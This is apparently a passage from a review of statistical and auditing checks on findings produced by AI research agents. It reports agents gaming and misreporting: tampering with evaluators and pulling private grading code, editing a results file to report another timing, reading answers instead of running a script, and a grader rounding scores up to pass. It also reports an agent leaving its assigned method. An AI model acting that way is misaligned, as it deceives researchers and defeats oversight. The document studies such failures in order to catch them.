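Agents have also tampered with evaluators directly. In July 2026, five OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Preventing such changes requires access controls, because an agent can ignore a specification that declares the evaluator off limits.

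### The same faults in human research

People make these mistakes too. Suchak and colleagues found health-survey papers that left out years of data or skipped corrections for multiple tests, and Hütten and colleagues found tuning sweeps presented as ablations. In seven of the 100 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues used, the released settings contradicted the text. Human authors also game evaluators. Luo and colleagues cite a report of researchers who hid messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers.

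None of these figures can be compared directly with the rates for agents. Salunkhe and colleagues found seven contradictions in 100 papers, but they weren't searching every project for faults. Fei and colleagues found a mismatch between method and code in 72.1% of runs, using a judge that was instructed to find dozens of faults. Suchak and colleagues chose a type of paper that they already suspected, and some of those papers' authors may have used AI.

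Neither Luo and colleagues nor Fei and colleagues ran their tests on human projects. A fair comparison would give the same judge the code, logs and drafts of human projects, with the same instructions. These records are hard to find because people rarely document every step, and a human project may look cleaner only because its failed runs weren't recorded.

Equal error rates for agents and people would be only partly reassuring. An agent that runs a hundred times as many experiments as a person would also produce a hundred times as many faulty ones, and someone or something would still need to catch each one.

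## Checks on automated findings

The easiest check is to write down, before an experiment runs, the metric, the threshold for calling a difference an effect, and the direction in which the score should move. DAGLoop does this for each design decision. Without this record, an agent can look at several measures afterwards and report the most favorable one. If the 665 useless changes from the earlier example of 700 are each tested at the 5% level on one declared metric, about 33 pass. If the agent can instead choose among three unrelated metrics after each run, a useless change has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14% chance of passing on at least one, and about 95 pass.

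A declaration takes minutes to write, but setting a sensible threshold requires several baseline runs to measure the noise. The declaration doesn't help if the metric is poor or if a variant changes more than its label indicates. The agent also must not be able to change the evaluator.

### A forecasting search with a fixed evaluator

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapts Karpathy's autoresearch to forecasting. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area GDP growth into one. A plain average is hard to beat. A 2019 method by Diebold and Shin drops some forecasters and moves the weights of the rest closer to equal, but the original study chose the method's two settings with hindsight. The agent had to find a rule for choosing them using only past data.

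A fixed program gave the agent's script only past data and measured the forecast error over 65 quarters, from 2000 to 2016. The agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) could edit only that script, and it logged every attempt as kept, discarded or crashed. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments and kept 149 changes. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025, another 36 quarters, only after the searches had ended, and then scored the final rules on them. The table gives each rule's error divided by that of the plain average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

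| Rule | Search data | Later data | Later data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Averaging up to six good forecasters (2019 study) | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

On the search data, all three rules look like clear successes. On the later data, the second rule's advantage shrinks from 49% to 19%, the first rule's shrinks from 14% to about 5%, and the third rule does worse than the plain average. Even for the two rules that keep an advantage, the evidence is weak, with one-sided p-values of 0.18 and 0.13, because 36 quarters are too few to detect modest gains.

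One ablation also gives a different result on the later data. In the third search, the agent added a second forecasting method to the blend. The final rule had a lower relative error than a similar earlier version without that method on the search data (0.808 versus 0.869), but a higher one on the later data (1.089 versus 1.020). When Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer GDP figures, the addition reduced the error on the later data from 0.995 to 0.962. An ablation scored only on the search data would have shown a clear gain from the addition, even though the direction of its effect is uncertain.

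A person reading the log can also see when a search has left its assigned topic. The instructions told the agent not to combine the 2019 method with others, but also suggested "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. In the second search, the agent abandoned the method altogether. It ranked forecasters by recent accuracy, took the median forecast of the best ones and corrected for their latest error. The evaluator couldn't flag this because the script ran and returned a valid forecast.

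The setup made forbidden edits detectable afterwards but didn't block them. The language model's training data may have included GDP figures from the later period, and an agent with internet access could download them. The later data also work as a check only once, because revising a rule after seeing the result makes those data part of the search.

### Running the winners again

Rerunning a machine-learning experiment with a new seed gives a fresh result without waiting for new data. In the earlier example, 35 of 700 changes were real improvements. A test with a 5% significance level and 50% power passed about 18 of them, along with 33 useless changes. The table shows how many of those 51 changes would remain after a retest, on average.

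| Retest | Real improvements | Useless changes | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 33.3 | 66% |
| One new run each, new baseline run | 8.8 | 1.7 | 16% |
| Three new runs each, three new baseline runs | 15.5 | 1.7 | 10% |
| One new run each, old baseline score | 11.7 | 8.1 | 41% |

Retesting at the same level and power leaves about 9 real improvements and 2 false ones. This makes the findings far more reliable but discards half of the real improvements that passed the first test. Running each change that passed three more times keeps most of those real improvements, but adds 156 runs to the original 700. Neither retest recovers the 17 or 18 real improvements that failed the first test.

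The last row shows why the baseline needs a new run too. If its first score was unlucky, many useless changes pass again.

Rerunning an ablation with new random seeds doesn't remove an error that every run shares. If a variant gets more training than the baseline, or the evaluator has a bug, the same misleading difference will reappear each time. New seeds also don't show whether a change helps only on the examples in the validation set. Checking that requires a held-out test set.

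### Limiting the share of false findings

Benjamini and Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that limits the false discovery rate directly. Suppose that ten ablations give these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

0.001, 0.008, 0.017, 0.019, 0.042, 0.048, 0.21, 0.35, 0.62, 0.88.

For m tests and a false discovery rate of q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, then reports the effects with the k smallest p-values. With ten tests and a rate of 5%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.019, is below its limit of 0.020, and no larger p-value is within its limit, so the procedure reports four effects. These include the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit of 0.015. Testing each ablation separately at 5% would have reported six effects, and the Bonferroni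 correction, which applies the limit of 0.005 to all ten tests, would have reported one.

The guarantee applies to the average over many studies, and it holds if the tests are independent or positively related. One-sided comparisons with a shared baseline usually meet this condition. The procedure also requires the p-value of every test, including those the agent abandoned, which is a good reason to keep a complete log.

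Correction can't make up for too few runs. The procedure would identify only about one of the 35 real improvements on average if applied to the 700 single runs at a rate of 10%. It would identify about 15, along with one false positive, if applied to a retest with three new runs of each of the 51 finalists.

### Tests added one at a time

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure requires all the results at once, but an agent that keeps proposing changes has no natural end point. The agent may also run more seeds when a result looks promising and stop once it becomes significant, which makes an ordinary p-value invalid.

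An *e-value* is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. It works like a bet in which you start with 1 unit of money and, for each new seed, stake half of what you have on the variant beating the baseline. A win multiplies your money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the variant makes no difference, it wins half the time and you gain nothing on average. The chance that your money ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often you look. Eight straight wins give 25.6, enough to report an effect at the 5% level, while one loss along the way raises the number of wins needed to ten.

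*POPPER*, a 2025 framework by Huang and colleagues, uses e-values to test a single hypothesis through a sequence of sub-hypotheses, according to *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). *POPPER* aims to limit the chance of wrongly confirming that hypothesis, so a long series of findings needs a further correction. The 2026 paper notes that research on "AI scientists" has not systematically assessed how reliable its findings are or given provable guarantees.

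Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, designed such a correction for loops that replace the current best program whenever they find a better one. The loop freezes each proposed change before testing it, then collects an e-value for it in every environment declared in advance, such as the development data and a separate audit set. The smallest of these e-values has to clear a threshold of

1 / (α × γ × (R + 1)),

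where α is the permitted false discovery rate, γ is this candidate's share of the total error allowance, and R is the number of changes accepted so far. With a 5% rate and an allowance split equally among 20 candidates, the first needs an e-value of 400. In the betting example that takes 15 straight wins instead of eight. Each acceptance makes the next one easier.

In 5,000 simulated searches, some changes raised the development score but lowered the audit score. When the gate used only development data, an average of 62% of the changes it accepted did not improve both scores. When it used both datasets, it accepted no false improvements in any search, but its best version found only 25% of the real ones. A rule that compared average gains on both datasets without a formal test found 87% of the real improvements, and 3.4% of the changes it accepted were false improvements. Its final programs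 also scored higher on the audit set (0.705 against 0.657). In this simulation, checking the second dataset prevented most of the false improvements. The strict test prevented the rest, but this benefit was smaller than the loss from the real improvements it missed.

Correcting for multiple tests matters more when most candidates are useless. In simulations with 500 useless changes, testing each one properly but without correcting for the number of tests led to at least one false acceptance 99.9% of the time. Correction also causes some real improvements to be missed, but newer ways of dividing the error allowance among tests can recover some of them. In another test with 500 candidates, of which 5% were real improvements, these methods found 89% of the real improvements instead of 62%, and the share of accepted changes that were false stayed below 0.1%.

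Guo also measured what happens when a loop uses the same data to choose a change and to test it. A useless change fixed in advance passed 0.05% of the time. When the loop used the test data to pick the best of 64 versions and then counted the same data as evidence, the pass rate rose to 3.8%. Restarting the test on new data brought it back to 0.06%. These results all come from simulations and small models, so nobody knows yet how much such a gate would slow a language-model agent.

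Treating related measurements as separate evidence can make a useless change look effective. When measurements were strongly correlated, a useless change crossed the threshold in 73% of trials, compared with 1.3% when each group of measurements counted as one observation. The same error would occur in an ablation study that counted one trained model's answers to 1,000 test questions as 1,000 independent training runs.

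### Auditing the evidence behind a score

Statistical tests assume that an experiment produced the numbers. In the ReproBridge study, Wang and colleagues checked this assumption with an auditor built from several agents. After a mechanical screen of the files, an agent called the Finder reads the code and logs and proposes specific violations, such as a copied score, an altered input to a formula, or a result selected after seeing the outcomes. A second agent, the Refuter, tries to overturn each accusation by checking whether the evidence exists, whether the fault affected the measurement, and whether the task allowed the choice. A panel examines any case that is still contested. The auditor rejects a result only if the violation is specific, it matters to the score, and the Refuter fails to overturn it.

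In the first evaluation, agents working from raw code produced 3,473 scores that matched the published ones, and Codex, the main auditor, rejected 330 of them (9.5%). With the packaged version of the code, it rejected 39 of 3,859 matching scores (1%).

In one case, an agent measured 32.5 seconds for a pass through the training data, but after the program finished it edited the results file to report 206 seconds, a projection for a larger dataset. Both figures were within the accepted range, so nobody could have found the substitution by comparing scores.

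Two people then checked 818 outcomes from eight papers and judged 39 invalid. Codex had caught 31 of these, and Claude Opus 5, tested as an alternative auditor, had caught 24. Each auditor wrongly rejected 4 of the 779 valid outcomes. The check covered the final verdicts, so it doesn't show how much the Refuter reduced wrong rejections. Many of the outcomes came from the same runs, so the rates are less certain than they would be with 818 independent cases.

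Audit results also depend on which model does the audit. Claude Opus 5 rejected none of the 1,952 matching scores that Opus 5 had produced, while Codex rejected 53. Claude may be more lenient towards its own model's work, but it was also more lenient than Codex with the other models. Until someone tests this directly, it is safer to have a model audit only scores that another model produced. Even a perfect auditor of this kind would accept an honest run that got a lucky seed.

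### Checking claims against the record

A further kind of check reads the written record without examining any execution. Liu and colleagues built one for their Agent-Native Research Artifact. An agent scores the artifact from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including whether each cited experiment supports its claim. For a causal claim, the rules require an ablation that isolates the cause. To test the checker, the researchers planted five faults in each of 23 artifacts:

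| Planted fault | Caught, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach recorded as a dead end | 23 |
| A narrow result becomes a universal claim | 23 |
| A claim no longer says what would refute it | 21 |
| An experiment points to a claim that doesn't exist | 5 |

The agent caught 95 of the 115 faults. It tends to miss one kind of broken link because it works through the claims one by one and never lists the experiments. An ordinary script can find such a link every time. The researchers say the artifact's structural check, which runs before this one, already covers the first, fourth and fifth types of fault in the table. The other two types are therefore the harder test, and the agent caught all 46 of those faults. But the planted faults were blatant, and the test didn't count objections to sound claims, so the rate of false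 alarms is unknown.

The agent's grades were less reliable than its findings. In 17 of the 23 artifacts, it rounded its average score up just enough to pass. It also flagged 22 of the dead-end claims as critical faults but gave the relevant aspect a 3 or 4, although the rules required a 1 or 2. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language model should only list faults and a program should calculate the grade.

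*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) uses a program to decide which claims can enter a paper. Each claim has an entry in a ledger and a list of required files, such as run records, a fixed baseline and an audit. The program allows a claim only after checking that its files exist, contain the required content or match a stored fingerprint. The ledger is kept outside the agent's conversation so that the agent can't quietly rewrite it. Blocked claims stay on record. The claim that *ResearchLoop* reduces unsupported statements was itself blocked until a controlled study existed.

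That study ran 16 report-writing tasks three times each. Roughly 5% of claims were unsupported, compared with roughly 13% under an ordinary research prompt, a difference of 8.4 percentage points (p = 0.08). The evidence is modest because there were only 16 tasks. A script counted a claim as supported if it came with a trace to evidence. The system forces agents to supply nearly the same thing, so the result is a poor measure of how good the evidence was.

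Xia and Wang also removed three parts of the system one at a time. The share of unsupported claims rose by 5.4 points without the evidence check, 3.4 without the list of research questions and 5.8 without the audit. These increases add up to 14.6 points, more than the total gain of 8.4. As in the earlier example with components A and B, the parts may depend on one another, though noise could also explain the mismatch.

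In their own project, the developers wrote a task's requirements in under five minutes. The larger risk is choosing the wrong requirements. If the only requirement is a results file, a file from the wrong experiment will meet it.

### Reading the logs

Agents also fail in ways that nobody anticipated. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators therefore have to examine what agents did as well as their final scores. In one case they collected, agents were supposed to run a script to reproduce a figure but read the answer from a text file instead. In other cases, agents failed because a tool was missing or the grader was too strict.

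Researchers checked a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks for an airline by looking for tasks that almost no agent solved, or on which better models did worse. Language models then read the instructions, logs and expected answers without seeing the grades, and people checked the results. Half the tasks were faulty. On average, agents solved 40.0% of the remaining 25 tasks five times out of five, compared with 20.8% of the full set. Faulty tasks can also hide the effect of a component in an ablation study, because a task that no version of the system can pass contributes nothing to the difference between versions.

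Kirgis and colleagues recommend choosing one question before reading the logs, checking that the logs contain the information needed to answer it, and testing the automatic labels against human judgements on logs that weren't used to write the labelling rules. Finally, evaluators should compare how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, without assuming that it caused the outcome. Reading logs by hand is a necessary start, but *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) warns that it isn't rigorous evidence without systematic statistics across the logs.

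A log can run to a million tokens, so having a language model read it can be expensive, and the model can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour is easier than doing the original task, and that a few readings cost less than many new runs. People can also read a random sample of logs. If a fault affects 5% of runs, a sample of 60 logs has about a 95% chance of including at least one instance, whether the study has 700 runs or 70,000. The baseline's logs should be read whether or not they fall in the sample, because a fault there affects every comparison.
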